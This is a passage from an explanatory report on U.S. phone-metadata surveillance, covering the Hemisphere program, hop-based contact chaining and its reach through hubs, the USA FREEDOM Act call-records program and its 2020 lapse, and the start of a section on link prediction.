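A basic search returned the target's direct contacts, usually for the past ninety days, and sometimes the city or state where a cell phone had been. Advanced searches returned more. Wyden (2023), a letter from Senator Ron Wyden to the Attorney General, quotes a second set of slides that offered "two levels of call detail records for one target number". Wyden took this to mean the records of everyone who had communicated with the target. On that reading, a request about Sam, the suspect in the earlier example, would return the records of Ana, Ben and Carl and reveal the numbers of Dina, Emil and Farah. Slaughter (2014)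 reported that the software could also expand a search from one target to "possibly significant numbers".

Since 2008, DEA policy has barred employees from getting the advanced product through a single request, but staff may not have known the rules well. The Intercept's *DEA Insiders Warned About Legality of Phone Tracking Program* (2025) reports that in 2008, after a senior agent raised "major concerns", agency lawyers approved a memorandum on how to request data, but nobody sent it to the field offices.

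Hemisphere was also used more often than the NSA program. The three centers handled 2,770 requests in 2012, when the NSA searched from fewer than 300 seeds. The difference shows how much more readily investigators could start a search when they needed only a subpoena. It doesn't show which program exposed more people, because many of the Hemisphere requests were probably basic ones.

Investigators also used Hemisphere outside drug cases. The slides list successes in cases involving jewelry robberies, a killing outside the drug trade and a man who impersonated a two-star general. In another case, someone phoned in bomb threats to schools and hospitals in South Carolina, and the caller ID falsely showed the number of a local drug trafficker. Hemisphere's analysis of calls to the threatened businesses led police to a Verizon customer. A White House paper attached to Wyden's letter describes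 the service as "strictly limited to counternarcotics investigations", but the officials who ran it told Wyden's staff that it was not, and the slides support their account.

### Replacement phones and secrecy

Of the 152 requests from the Northwest region in 2012 and 2013, 106 were for "dropped phone" searches. Drug traffickers often discard prepaid phones, and investigators used these searches to try to identify the replacements.

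The slides describe the method only briefly. Analysts graded a report on calls the phones had in common, compared the dates when each phone was in use and ranked the candidates by probability. This is much like AT&T's fraud matching, with the discarded phone in place of the closed account. The slides do not mention communities of interest, however. One DEA analyst estimated that Hemisphere identified relevant numbers about 80 percent of the time, but the Office of the Inspector General could not confirm the figure.

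If a search turns up someone whose calls merely resemble the suspect's, as in the example of Max's sister, agents may end up reading the records of a person who has done nothing wrong. Marc Rotenberg, then president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this point to the Associated Press in 2013, according to EPIC.

Such mistakes would be hard to discover, because the slides told investigators "to never refer to Hemisphere in any official document". Investigators were to use its results only as leads, then subpoena the same calls from the target's own phone company and cite those records. If they had to mention the Hemisphere results, they were to describe them as information from an AT&T subpoena. Lawyers use the term "parallel construction" for re-creating evidence from another source in this way.

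The Office of the Inspector General saw nothing inherently wrong with parallel construction, which it compared to confirming a confidential tip, but warned that it must not keep prosecutors from determining what they have to disclose to the defense. Disclosure matters most for replacement phones, because a defendant who knows only about the second subpoena can't ask how many other phones the analyst considered or how closely the next-best candidate matched.

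### Was an ordinary subpoena enough?

When Hemisphere became public, the Justice Department argued that it was the same lawful, long-standing practice of subpoenaing phone companies, only faster. AT&T kept the records, and each DEA subpoena named a target and a case. AT&T could answer in 48 hours, while other companies took one to three months, by which time a trafficker might have changed phones again. The White House paper added that AT&T checked the legal authority for every request.

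This argument is largely convincing for basic searches. A conventional subpoena would produce much the same list of calls. The government also never held the other customers' records, so Hemisphere was less intrusive than the NSA program in that respect.

The defense is weaker for advanced searches. Jeramie Scott, a lawyer at EPIC, told The Intercept that finding a replacement phone probably required AT&T to carry out its own analysis, which goes well beyond handing over existing business records. AT&T had to compare the calls of people not named in any subpoena in order to find a number the investigator did not yet have. The Office of the Inspector General also rejected the DEA's argument that Hemisphere was outside the scope of the review because it was not a DEA program and its searches were targeted. The office wrote that the legal and privacy issues "may change but do not disappear"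 when a company mines its own data for the police.

Some officials also had doubts about Hemisphere. In August 2010 the FBI suspended its use of the program for several months, and when it let agents return, it restricted what they could request. The DEA did not complete a thorough written legal analysis until January 2013, more than five years after the program began. That analysis found the program lawful but remained a draft. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that the DEA had never properly established whether its subpoena power and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act allowed it to obtain such reports.

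From the 1990s until mid-2013, the DEA also ran its own bulk collection, obtaining records of all calls that several phone companies carried from the United States to countries it associated with drugs. Searches required reasonable articulable suspicion, the same phrase the FISA court used. From 2014 the agency instead sent the companies lists of specific numbers. Investigators still had to show suspicion, which they did by choosing a general category, such as a confidential informant, from a drop-down menu. The agency typically asked for no more than one sentence of further explanation, and its audits mainly checked that investigators had chosen a category.

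### Funding and current status

The White House drug office gave Hemisphere between $500,000 and $1.45 million a year from 2009 to 2012. The Obama administration suspended this funding in 2013, but some regional anti-drug offices contracted with AT&T directly, and the service continued under the name Data Analytical Services. The Trump administration resumed the funding in 2017. The Biden administration awarded no new money in 2021, when leftover funds kept the service running, but awarded $270,000 in 2022.

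These are small sums for access to what Wyden described as trillions of records. They reached AT&T as grants through a regional office in Houston. According to Wyden, this arrangement let the program avoid the privacy assessment that the Justice Department would have had to do if the DEA had paid directly. EPIC's *Data Analytical Services (DAS) Program* reports that EPIC's requests for such an assessment never produced one.

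In September 2024 the Biden administration told Wyden's office that it had stopped funding the program. The service may have continued, since regional offices had paid for it themselves the last time White House money ran out. In March 2025, after pressure from Wyden and Representative Andy Biggs, the Justice Department released a less redacted version of the 2019 review. The White House did not answer The Intercept's questions about it. It is unclear whether AT&T was still running such searches for police in 2026.

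## How many people two or three hops reach

A hop limit restricts how far a search can extend from a suspect, but not how many people it can include. During the debate of 2013 and 2014, estimates of how many people one search could reach ranged from thousands to millions. The disagreement was partly about arithmetic and partly about the structure of real phone networks, which researchers outside the government had barely begun to measure.

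### The arithmetic of 2013 and 2014

Most early estimates assumed that everyone has the same number of contacts and that no two people share any. If each person adds *d* new contacts to the chain, hop *h* contains *d*ʰ people. The total within *h* hops, counting the seed as 1, is

1 + *d* + *d*² + … + *d*ʰ = (*d*ʰ⁺¹ − 1) ÷ (*d* − 1)

The outermost hop makes up nearly all of this total, so most estimates ignored the rest.

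PCLOB assumed 75 contacts per person, so a seed leads to 75 × 75 = 5,625 people at the second hop and 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 at the third. According to Breslow, President Obama's review group assumed 100 contacts and got 10,000 people at the second hop.

| New contacts per person | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 | 2,560,000 |
| 75 | 5,625 | 421,875 | 31,640,625 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

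After a Senate hearing in July 2013, Newsday's *With 'hops,' NSA gets millions of phone records* reported the best-known estimate of the time, that a three-hop search would let the government mine the records of 2.5 million Americans if the average person called 40 others. HuffPost's *The NSA's Reach Might Be Even Bigger Than We Thought* attributes a similar estimate to the American Civil Liberties Union. But at 40 contacts per person, three hops reach only 64,000 people, and reaching 2.5 million takes a fourth hop.

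The extra step probably came from the third-hop records, according to *MetaPhone*, a study Jonathan Mayer and Patrick Mutchler ran as graduate students at Stanford. If the NSA gets the complete records of everyone at the third hop, it also sees whom those people called. In the example of Sam, the NSA would get the records of Hana, the doctor, which would reveal Ivan, the patient at hop four.

PCLOB's description of the software does not support the popular figure, because a three-hop search opened complete records only as far as the second hop. If each person had 40 contacts, the search would have opened the complete records of about 1,600 people and shown the numbers of another 64,000. The popular figure was about forty times too high on its own assumptions, because "three hops" can count either to the last people whose numbers appear or to the last people whose records the agency opens.

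### Hubs and shared friends

The assumptions are also wrong in two ways, which push the result in opposite directions. People who know each other tend to have friends in common, which makes the real number smaller. Sam's three contacts, Ana, Ben and Carl, also have three contacts each, so the formula predicts 3 × 3 = 9 people at the second hop. The second hop actually reaches only Dina, Emil and Farah. Of the nine entries in Ana, Ben and Carl's contact lists, three are Sam, two are Ana and Carl listing each other, and Emil appears twice.

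Hubs make the real number larger. Suppose a seed has 40 contacts, one of which is a pizza parlor with 5,000 customers. The other 39 contacts, with 40 new contacts each, lead to 1,560 people at the second hop, and the pizza parlor adds 5,000 more. If each of these people also has 40 new contacts, the third hop contains more than a quarter of a million people.

| Assumptions, for one seed with 40 contacts | Hop 2 | Hop 3 |
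|---|---|---|
| Everyone has 40 new contacts | 1,600 | 64,000 |
| Only 20 of each person's contacts are new | 800 | 16,000 |
| One of the seed's contacts is the pizza parlor | 6,560 | 262,400 |

This can happen even if the seed never calls a hub. If one of Sam's contacts orders the pizza, the other customers are at the third hop. Mayer and Mutchler also described a path with two hubs. Skype appeared to place its users' outgoing calls from a small set of shared numbers. If one Skype user phones a suspect and another phones FedEx, both calls may come from the same number. The chain then runs from the suspect to Skype to FedEx to anyone who has called FedEx about a parcel.

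Real networks have hubs much bigger than a pizza parlor. The Laboratory for Web Algorithmics' *hu-tel-2006* describes a graph of Hungarian Telekom's call records over eight months of 2006. It contains 2.3 million numbers. Each called about 20 others on average, but one received calls from 46,692 others. With 20 contacts per person, the formula predicts 400 people at the second hop, but the second hop from anyone who had called that one number reached more than 46,000.

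### The Stanford studies

Mayer and Mutchler measured the effect of hubs with volunteers, who installed an app that collected the call and text logs on their Android phones. By May 2014 close to 600 people had taken part. Only one pair had ever called each other, so the researchers expected a disconnected network.

More than 90 percent of the participants belonged to a single connected group. In that group, the average participant was within two hops of over 10 percent of the others and within four hops of over 65 percent. T-Mobile's voicemail number alone linked 17.5 percent of participants. According to Breslow, calls to or from Skype linked about 10 percent, Comcast 7 percent and FedEx 4 percent. Robocallers linked up to 2.6 percent, so a person could be two hops from a suspect because the same telemarketer had called them both.

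Three hops were harder to measure because the researchers had no records for most of the people the volunteers had called, so they ran a simulation 10,000 times. Each run started with a random participant as the seed. If one of the seed's contacts was a hub, the researchers followed its links to other participants. If a contact was an unknown number, they gave it a one-in-two chance of representing another random participant, and if it did, they followed that participant's links through hubs. The simulation consistently reached a majority of participants.

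In 2016 Mayer, Mutchler and John Mitchell, a Stanford professor, published a fuller analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It used more than 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts from 823 volunteers, and tested how easily someone could put names to the numbers. It estimated, as Hines quotes in *Study Reveals Exactly How Easy It Is for the NSA to Spy*, that until 2013 analysts had legal authority to access the phone records of most of the U.S. population, and that under the later rules one seed would give access to the records of about 25,000 subscribers.

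Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016) explains that the lower estimate combines the two-hop limit with two other changes: it assumes eighteen months of records instead of five years, and a search that does not follow national hubs. The two figures alone don't show how much each change contributed to the drop. Mutchler seems to have thought that the hubs mattered most. He told Hines that they make any limit on hops "mostly useless" unless someone removes them before the NSA can search the data.

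The NSA could remove high-volume numbers, but did not have to. PCLOB wrote that technical staff "may" take them out, and Mayer and Mutchler found nothing in the FISA court's opinions that required it. Removing national hubs would also leave local ones. Boing Boing (2016) notes that a research paper from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, called these "pizza nodes", after neighborhood pizza parlors. The article also says that two hops from a suspect capture nearly everyone, which could only be true if the search follows the largest hubs.

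Even without national hubs, the two-hop estimate of 25,000 is more than four times PCLOB's. The formula gives 25,000 if each person adds about 158 new contacts, roughly twice the number PCLOB assumed. The program that followed far exceeded both estimates. PCLOB later reported that fourteen court orders had yielded records on more than 19 million phone numbers, about 1.4 million per order.

The volunteers were not a good sample of the country, because they chose to take part and each needed an Android phone and a Facebook account. The researchers themselves called the data "small and unrepresentative". The volunteers' logs covered only about six months, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016), so the researchers had to extrapolate to longer periods. No one outside the government knew whether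 terrorism suspects used their phones as these volunteers did.

Mayer replied that the causes of the problem "weren't sample-specific". This is convincing for the existence of hubs, since T-Mobile customers call the same voicemail system whether or not they join a study. It is less convincing for the percentages, because a sample with more T-Mobile customers would have produced higher percentages, and the three-hop result depends partly on the one-in-two chance that the researchers chose. The study also had little data on how much shared friends reduce the total, because so few of the volunteers knew each other.

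### A network of 1.4 million phones

A larger study, *Detrimental network effects in privacy* (Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2023), could measure both effects. It analyzed four weeks of calls and texts among 1.4 million customers of one mobile phone company, and counted two people as connected if they had called or texted each other at least once.

The researchers measured exposure in two ways. Node observability is the share of people who are seeds or within *k* hops of one. Edge observability is the share of connections the search reveals, which are those with at least one end within *k* − 1 hops of a seed. Both are averages over randomly chosen seeds.

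Sam's network has eleven people and eleven connections. A two-hop search from Sam covers seven of the people (64 percent) and reveals eight of the connections (73 percent). A third hop raises these figures to 82 and 91 percent. The search reveals the connection between Ana and Carl, for example, even though neither is a suspect.

If a fraction *p* of all phones are seeds, the chance that a search reveals a particular connection is approximately

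1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

Here *m* is the number of people within *k* − 1 hops of either end of a connection, including the two ends. At one hop *m* is always 2, so a search with 1 percent of phones as seeds reveals about 2 percent of the connections, whatever the network's structure.

At two hops, the chance of revealing a connection depends heavily on how many contacts the two people have. Suppose 0.01 percent of phones are seeds. If each person has nine contacts, at most 18 phones would reveal the connection if used as seeds (*m* ≤ 18), and the chance of revealing it is under 0.2 percent. If one of them is a hub with 40,000 contacts, the chance is 98 percent.

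Houssiau and colleagues found that when 0.01 percent of the network's phones (about 140) were seeds, a two-hop search revealed 18.6 percent of all connections and a three-hop search revealed 86.6 percent. Cutting the search from three hops to two therefore greatly reduced what it exposed in this network, but two hops still exposed far more than one would expect from so few seeds.

Much of the 18.6 percent must come from hubs, which are very busy numbers. *Quantifying Surveillance in the Networked Age*, an earlier version of the study by Radaelli, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2018), gives the number of connections as 6 million, or fewer than nine contacts per person. Connections between people with so few contacts would produce an average far below 18.6 percent. Many of the connections in the two-hop figure therefore probably link a customer to a hub and reveal little about the customer. The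 third hop is more intrusive because it opens the records of everyone who has been in touch with the hub.

The 2018 version is also the source of the widely quoted figure that searching from 1 percent of people under a two-hop rule exposes 46 percent of all communications. The published version does not repeat that figure. The two results don't conflict, because the earlier one assumes a hundred times as many seeds. Both measure the share of connected pairs, not of calls, so two people who talk every day count the same as two who exchanged one text.

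The two versions differ in how much importance they give to shared friends. The researchers compared the phone network with artificial ones, some built around hubs and others around tight clusters of friends. At two and three hops, a search exposed the most people in networks with hubs and the fewest in clustered ones. The real network had both features. Two contacts of the same person were also in contact with each other about 16 percent of the time, which almost never happened in a random network of the same size. Radaelli and colleagues concluded that clustering limited the effect of the hubs. Houssiau and colleagues found the phone network about as exposed as the artificial one with hubs, which suggests that clustering gives little protection when a search can pass through a hub.

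Neither version estimates what the NSA did. In the United States, 0.01 percent of the population would be more than 30,000 seeds, but the agency used fewer than 300 in 2012. The share is more realistic for ordinary police work. Houssiau and colleagues cite a French agency with over 10,000 phone numbers under surveillance at any time, equal to about 0.015 percent of the country's population. Choosing seeds at random is another simplification, because real suspects often know each other and searches from their phones would overlap more. The data also leaves out calls to customers of other companies, so people had more contacts than it shows.

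### What a hop limit leaves open

A one-hop limit comes closest to fixing how many people a search reaches, because the search returns only the seed's own contacts. An official can count them before deciding whether to go further. From the second hop on, the total depends on whom other people have called, which an official approving a seed can't know from the evidence against the suspect.

A two-hop search from one seed can reach more people than a three-hop search from another, although with the same seed and records, three hops always reach at least as many people as two. A two-hop search through T-Mobile's voicemail number could have reached tens of millions of people, since the company had over 45 million subscribers. A three-hop search from someone whose chain contains no hubs might reach fewer than 64,000.

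The total can also grow while the hop limit stays the same. If keeping records longer doubles the average number of contacts, the formula gives four times as many people at the second hop and eight times as many at the third. In the 2018 version of the phone company study, a two-hop search exposed 32 percent of connections with seven days of records and 46 percent with a month. Counting texts as well as calls, or counting a single call as a contact, has a similar effect.

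To cap how many people a search can return, a rule would have to limit more than hops. If it allowed *s* seeds and did not let the search continue through any phone number with more than *D* contacts, two hops could return at most *s*(*D* + *D*²) people besides the seeds. With 300 seeds and a cutoff of 200 contacts, the maximum is about 12 million. The real total would be lower because most people have fewer than 200 contacts and many share them, but the maximum is still high for a rule that keeps the search from continuing through hubs.

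Such a cutoff itself intrudes on privacy, because software has to count the contacts of every number in the database to find the hubs. Mayer and Mutchler noted that the FISA court seemed to regard the NSA's removal of high-volume numbers as an additional intrusion for this reason.

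## The two-hop law and why its program stopped, 2014 to 2020

On January 17, 2014, President Obama announced that NSA analysts would follow call records only two hops from a seed, and that the FISA court would approve each seed except in emergencies. The court wrote both changes into its orders the next month. The phone companies still sent the NSA everyone's records, so the limit reduced what a search could return but not what the database held.

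Congress ended the bulk collection with the USA FREEDOM Act, which Obama signed on June 2, 2015, less than a month after the appeals court rejected the government's reading of "relevant". After a 180-day transition, the companies would keep their own records and hand over only those connected to a court-approved seed. This new program lasted less than four years. *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, from the watchdog group POGO, describes it as a concession the bill's sponsors made to win the intelligence agencies' support.

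### What the statute allowed

The government had to start from a "specific selection term", which for call records meant a term identifying one individual, account or personal device. This was usually a phone number but could be a handset's serial number. The government had to show reasonable articulable suspicion that the term was associated with a foreign power engaged in international terrorism, or with an agent of one. An order could run for 180 days and covered old records as well as new ones.

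The act let the government obtain up to two sets of records. The companies first produced the call records for the selection term. The government could then use "session-identifying information or a telephone calling card number" from those records to demand a second set, but not a third. A call detail record could not include the content of a call, a customer's name, address or financial information, or location data from cell towers or GPS.

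The wording of the second production worried some readers because "session-identifying information" covers more than calls. emptywheel's *NSA Privacy Officer Rebecca Richards Explains What Connection Chaining Is!* (2016) argued that the term could include web cookies, so two people might be a hop apart without ever calling or texting each other. The House committee's limits on what counts as a link suggest otherwise. The program's records also contained no email addresses or other online identifiers, according to a 2020 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

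### How the NSA collected the second hop

The same report explains how the NSA carried out an order. With Sam from the earlier example as the suspect, it would have gone like this:

1. NSA and FBI staff put together the evidence about Sam's number, and Justice Department lawyers draft an application to the FISA court. Drafting often took days or weeks. In an emergency the Attorney General could approve the number first and seek the court's approval within seven days, but even this could take many hours.
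2. The NSA looks for Sam's direct contacts in metadata it already holds, including calls it intercepted abroad under Executive Order 12333. Suppose it finds a call between Sam and Carl.
3. Software that PCLOB calls "System 1" sends Sam's and Carl's numbers to the phone companies.
4. The companies search their records for both numbers. Sam's records show calls with Ana and Ben, and Carl's show calls with Emil.
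5. System 1 checks that each record carries the code of a valid court order and that its roughly fifty fields look plausible, for example that the date field contains a date. It holds back any record that fails.
6. The remaining records go into the NSA's metadata repository. Ana and Ben are new direct contacts of Sam, so System 1 automatically sends their numbers to the companies, which return calls with Dina and Farah.
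7. The cycle repeats until the order expires.

The companies therefore returned only one hop at a time, and the NSA got the second hop by sending the results back to them. Let *C*(*v*) be the contacts of a number *v* in the companies' records, and let *N*(*s*) be the contacts the NSA already knew for the seed number *s*. The first hop was every number in *C*(*s*) or *N*(*s*). The second hop included every number in *C*(*v*) for each *v* in the first hop.

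This means that an American phone company could have to hand over someone's records because of a call the NSA picked up abroad without a court order. The company would have to search for Carl's calls even if it had no record of contact between him and Sam. The FISA court had approved Sam's number as a seed but had never considered Carl's.

Distances could also change during an order. If Dina, at hop two, phoned Sam directly, she would move to hop one and the NSA could ask for her contacts, including her father, Gus, who had been one hop beyond the limit. A new call can shorten the distance between two people but never lengthen it, so as long as the NSA kept the old records, the same two-hop limit could cover more people each week.

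Landau and Lubin (2020) explain in *Examining the Anomalies, Explaining the Value* that the NSA also searched its archives for other identifiers belonging to the same target, such as a second SIM card used in the same handset. These connections did not count as hops. Such matching can be essential. After the attempted bombings in London in July 2005, Hussain Osman fled to Rome with a new SIM card, but the police tracked his phone because he was using the same handset. emptywheel warned that if the NSA wrongly matched a prepaid phone to a suspect, the phone companies would give it the call records of people who had nothing to do with the case.

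The act also did less than the old court orders to control searches of records the NSA had already received. Under the bulk program, an analyst could search the main database only from an approved seed. The procedures for the new program did not regulate searches, so they did not require the NSA to justify or even track a search for an American's number. In practice the NSA did both, because its analysts used a general search tool that required a foreign intelligence purpose for every search and a written justification for searches about U.S. persons. PCLOB called this an ancillary benefit of the tool, which the NSA had chosen because it was convenient.

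### Ninety-four orders, a billion records

The NSA received few orders but a great many records.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court orders | 40 | 40 | 14 |
| Targets | 42 | 40 | 11 |
| Call detail records received | 151 million | 534 million | 434 million |
| Records per order | 3.8 million | 13 million | 31 million |
| Search terms associated with U.S. persons | 22,360 | 31,196 | 164,682 |

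The record counts include duplicates. The 434 million records of 2018 involved about 19 million different phone numbers, still a large number for eleven targets. The search-term counts are harder to interpret because analysts often ran a batch of terms against several databases at once, and the counts include email addresses that could never have matched a phone record. The 2018 jump in search terms may therefore reflect bigger batches more than greater interest in Americans' calls.

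Landau and Lubin, a cybersecurity professor and a legal scholar, tried to work out how a single order could produce millions of records. One reason is that a single call can generate several records. If the caller and the recipient use different phone companies, each company has its own record. A search may also return the same call under the phone number, the SIM card and the handset. On their assumptions, a suspect who calls two people, each of whom calls two others, could generate 40,000 records during one order. If the companies also supply three years of old records, the total rises to 240,000.

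Landau and Lubin then considered a real plot, the 2005 assassination of Rafik Hariri, a former prime minister of Lebanon. The assassins used separate sets of phones for different groups and also carried personal phones. Landau and Lubin estimated that two hops from one group leader would yield about 320,000 records in 180 days. About half would come from the phones of relatives and friends who had no part in the plot, but the total was still less than a tenth of the average per order in 2016.

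Hubs could account for much of the difference. If the leader calls a busy doctor's office, the second hop includes every patient who has phoned it. The NSA had no interest in such records, but it often could not recognize a hub until the second hop arrived and showed how many contacts the number had. Under the bulk program, technicians could look for hubs in the database before an analyst searched it. Leaving the records with the companies protected most people's privacy, but it took away that option and made hubs harder to keep out. Landau and Lubin thought it safe to assume that analysts did not examine the hub records.

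### Wrong numbers

Between early 2016 and mid-2019, the government sent the FISA court about a dozen notices of problems with the program. Some of the problems were ordinary mistakes. In one case, the FBI had information that undercut an application but did not pass it on in time, because the analyst responsible was on leave. In another, a company sent records three days after an order expired, and System 1 kept the records away from analysts.

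The more serious problem was that one company's system had been putting incorrect entries in the field for the number that received a call. The public version of PCLOB's report redacts these entries, but they looked enough like valid data for System 1 to accept them and then request the contacts of the wrong numbers. Greg Nojeim of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said at a conference that a single faulty record among a suspect's direct contacts could bring in a "huge number" of faulty ones a step further out, according to FCW's *'Technical irregularities' plagued contact chaining at NSA* (2019).

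A hop limit can't prevent this kind of error. Suppose a faulty record shows that Sam, a terrorism suspect, called Jude, when no such call took place. Jude is now one hop from Sam, and everyone Jude calls is two hops away. Auditors who counted the hops correctly would all get this result, because the mistake is in the link itself. The NSA had written in 2016 that it played no role in ensuring that the companies' records matched the actual calls. Its software checked only whether a record looked valid, and PCLOB gave this as a reason the errors took years to discover.

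Another company's system produced inaccurate records for two years. The government had relied on some of these records in four applications to the FISA court, and reported this in April 2018. The NSA deleted everything it had obtained through the four applications and withdrew one intelligence report. It then searched the other companies' data and found similar errors.

By May 2018 the NSA knew that neither it nor the companies could identify all the faulty records, so it decided to delete every record it had received from the companies under the act. The deletion began on May 23, according to the notice quoted by emptywheel. The agency checked its intelligence reports again and found that none still in circulation relied on the bad data.

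FCW wrote that the errors had led the NSA to collect hundreds of millions of unauthorized records, but that figure is closer to the number of records the NSA deleted than to the number the errors affected. PCLOB put the affected records at a fraction of one percent of the total, which could still mean millions because the total was more than a billion. The NSA had to delete valid records too because it could not separate them from the invalid ones.

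The NSA kept collecting after the deletion, and later in 2018 it found more incorrect data from one company. This time the company and the NSA could not fix the problem. The government maintained that the records were lawful because they contained valid "session-identifying information", the phrase that had worried emptywheel. It told the FISA court this, and the court never explicitly ruled on it.

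The NSA let its last order expire in early 2019. It deleted the remaining records that year, except those supporting reports it had already issued, and decided to dismantle System 1.

### Fifteen intelligence reports

The program cost about $100 million and contributed to fifteen intelligence reports in four years. The NSA considered this "extremely low" and told PCLOB that it would expect thousands or tens of thousands of reports from a program of this length and cost. In a separate statement, Adam Klein, the board's chairman, used a lower benchmark of hundreds or thousands, but the program fell far short of that too. Even the bulk program produced 277 reports in its first three years under the court.

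One report followed a machete attack at a restaurant in Columbus, Ohio, in February 2016, and two followed the mass shooting at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando that June. The others concerned people with suspected ties to terrorism, such as a possible recruiter for the Islamic State (ISIS). Board staff read fourteen of the fifteen reports and found them similar. They were mostly charts of a target's contacts that combined the companies' records with data from other sources, so a reader often could not tell what the program had added.

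The FBI later went through all fifteen to find out.

| What the FBI found | Reports |
|---|---|
| The information was already in its files | 11 |
| It had obtained the same information by other legal means | 2 |
| The information was new | 2 |

The FBI used one of the two new reports to vet a person and decided to take no further action. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020) quotes the board as saying that the other contained new information about a phone number the authorities already knew. The bureau opened a foreign intelligence investigation because of that report.

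That investigation is the program's best result, but it is weak support for collecting a second hop. PCLOB wrote that the report contained relevant "first hop" information from the program, along with information obtained under another legal authority. The FBI can get first-hop information, meaning a suspect's direct contacts, with an ordinary subpoena.

The board members disagreed about how much the second hop mattered. Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze argued that it was useful, giving the example of a suspect who reaches a terrorist leader through an unknown go-between. The example makes sense, but the public part of the board's report includes no case like it. Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, who doubted that the program was constitutional, had the stronger evidence on this point. A court deciding whether a search is reasonable under the Fourth Amendment weighs the intrusion against what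 the government gains, and the government had gained little from records on millions of people. The evidence is incomplete, however, because the government blacked out most details of the cases.

### Why phone records had lost value

Landau and Lubin argue that the program failed mainly because terrorism and telephones had both changed. The NSA began collecting call records to find people like the September 11 hijackers in San Diego who had called an al Qaeda safe house in Yemen. The NSA had been listening to the Yemeni end but did not learn where the other end was until too late. At that time al Qaeda was centralized, and its planners gave operatives detailed instructions, often by phone, so a chain of calls could lead from a known planner to an unknown attacker.

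The attackers of the 2010s had usually radicalized online and had little contact with anyone in a terrorist organization. Landau and Lubin cite a study that found an average of 1.2 attackers per attack in the United States between 2003 and 2017. Contact chaining from a lone attacker's phone would mostly turn up family, friends and local businesses. Terrorists who did communicate with each other had moved to internet messaging apps, which the program did not cover. The NSA could collect many of those messages under Section 702. Over roughly the same four years, it issued 12,474 reports about U.S. persons based at least partly on information collected under that provision.

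The NSA's comments to PCLOB support this explanation. The agency said ordinary phone metadata was unlikely to show a suspect's complete social network, because people also communicated in other ways. But the number of attackers is an imperfect measure of whom an attacker knew. Someone can attack alone after months of talking to a recruiter on an app, and the use of the app matters more than the size of the cell.

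Other problems probably reduced the yield further. An order could take weeks to obtain, and in the meantime analysts searched for the same contacts in data they already had. Once they knew about the errors, they also hesitated to rely on the companies' records alone. The NSA kept using the program anyway. PCLOB's impression was that it did so because it felt obliged to use every authority it had in case one revealed a plot.

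Landau and Lubin put much of the blame on Congress, which created the program in 2015 without carefully examining whether call records were still useful. The public debate had mostly been about privacy and legality. PCLOB had reported more than a year earlier that collecting call records had shown minimal value, but a targeted version with two hops looked like a reasonable compromise.

### What lapsed in March 2020

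The Trump administration asked Congress to renew the program permanently even though the NSA had stopped using it. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, argued that terrorists' habits and technology would keep changing, so the government might need the program again. The authority was due to expire in December 2019, but according to FCW, Congress extended it to March 15, 2020, in a short-term funding measure.

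In March 2020 the House passed a bill that would have repealed the call-records program and kept the rest of Section 215. The Senate passed an amended version in May, but President Trump threatened a veto and the two chambers never agreed on a final text. The whole provision therefore expired, including powers that most lawmakers had wanted to keep.

When Section 215 expired, the law went back to the older business-records provision it had replaced. That provision lets the FBI ask the FISA court for records only from transport companies, hotels and similar lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, not from phone companies. The expired rules still apply to investigations that began before March 15, 2020, and to offenses that began or occurred before then. In 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 without reviving the call-records program.

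The lapse removed both the power to demand a second hop automatically and the only statutory cap on the number of hops. The government can still obtain call records with grand jury subpoenas, court orders and national security letters. The USA FREEDOM Act's permanent rules require the FBI to base each letter on a specific person, entity, phone number or account, which rules out bulk collection, but they do not limit how far that person may be from a suspect.

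An agent can therefore get Sam's records, notice the calls with Ana and send another letter for Ana's. If those make Dina relevant to the investigation, the agent can ask for Dina's records as well. PCLOB described this step-by-step expansion as the FBI's alternative to the program. It is slower than System 1, and an official has to justify each number before the next step, so it is unlikely to pull in millions of strangers through a hub. But it has no fixed stopping point. Under the 2015 act, Ivan, four hops from Sam, was out of reach unless a new call shortened the distance. Now, whether the FBI can get Ivan's records depends on whether someone there considers them relevant.

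Executive Order 12333 did not change when the act's provisions expired, so chaining through metadata the NSA collects abroad still has no hop limit.

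## Links inferred by machine learning

The hop limits that lapsed in 2020 counted recorded contacts, which show only part of anyone's social network. Software can fill some of the gaps by inferring links from patterns in the data. An inferred link may lead an investigator to an accomplice, or it may be wrong. Either way, it can change how many hops separate other people from the suspect.

### Counting shared contacts

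Computer scientists call the basic task link prediction. In *The Link Prediction Problem for Social Networks*, Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg (2004) ask which unlinked pairs of people in a current network will soon form a link. They mention terrorist networks as one application, because an analyst could conjecture that two people are working together even if no one has observed them in contact.

The simplest method counts shared contacts. In the earlier example, Sam and Emil never call each other, but both talk to Ben and Carl, so they score 2. Sam and Dina share only Ana and score 1.

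The Adamic-Adar score, named after the two researchers who proposed it, gives hubs less weight, as AT&T's fraud matching did:

score(*x*, *y*) = the sum, over every shared contact *z*, of 1 ÷ log(degree of *z*)

Suppose two people share three contacts, with 5, 20 and 1,000 contacts of their own. With natural logarithms, the score is about 1.10.

| Shared contact | Degree | 1 ÷ log(degree) |
|---|---|---|
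| A relative | 5 | 0.62 |
| A colleague | 20 | 0.33 |
| A pizza parlor | 1,000 | 0.14 |
| Total | | 1.10 |

The discount for hubs is fairly mild. Two people whose only shared contacts are three businesses of this size would score 0.43, more than two people who share only the colleague.

Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg tested such methods on co-authorship among physicists. The software used collaborations from 1994 to 1996 to predict new pairs of co-authors for 1997 to 1999. In condensed matter physics, 1,150 new pairs formed among the active authors, so the researchers allowed each method 1,150 predictions.

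| Method | Correct predictions out of 1,150 |
|---|---|
| Picking pairs at random | about 2 |
| Picking random pairs two hops apart | about 42 |
| Counting shared contacts | 69 |
| Adamic-Adar | 92 |

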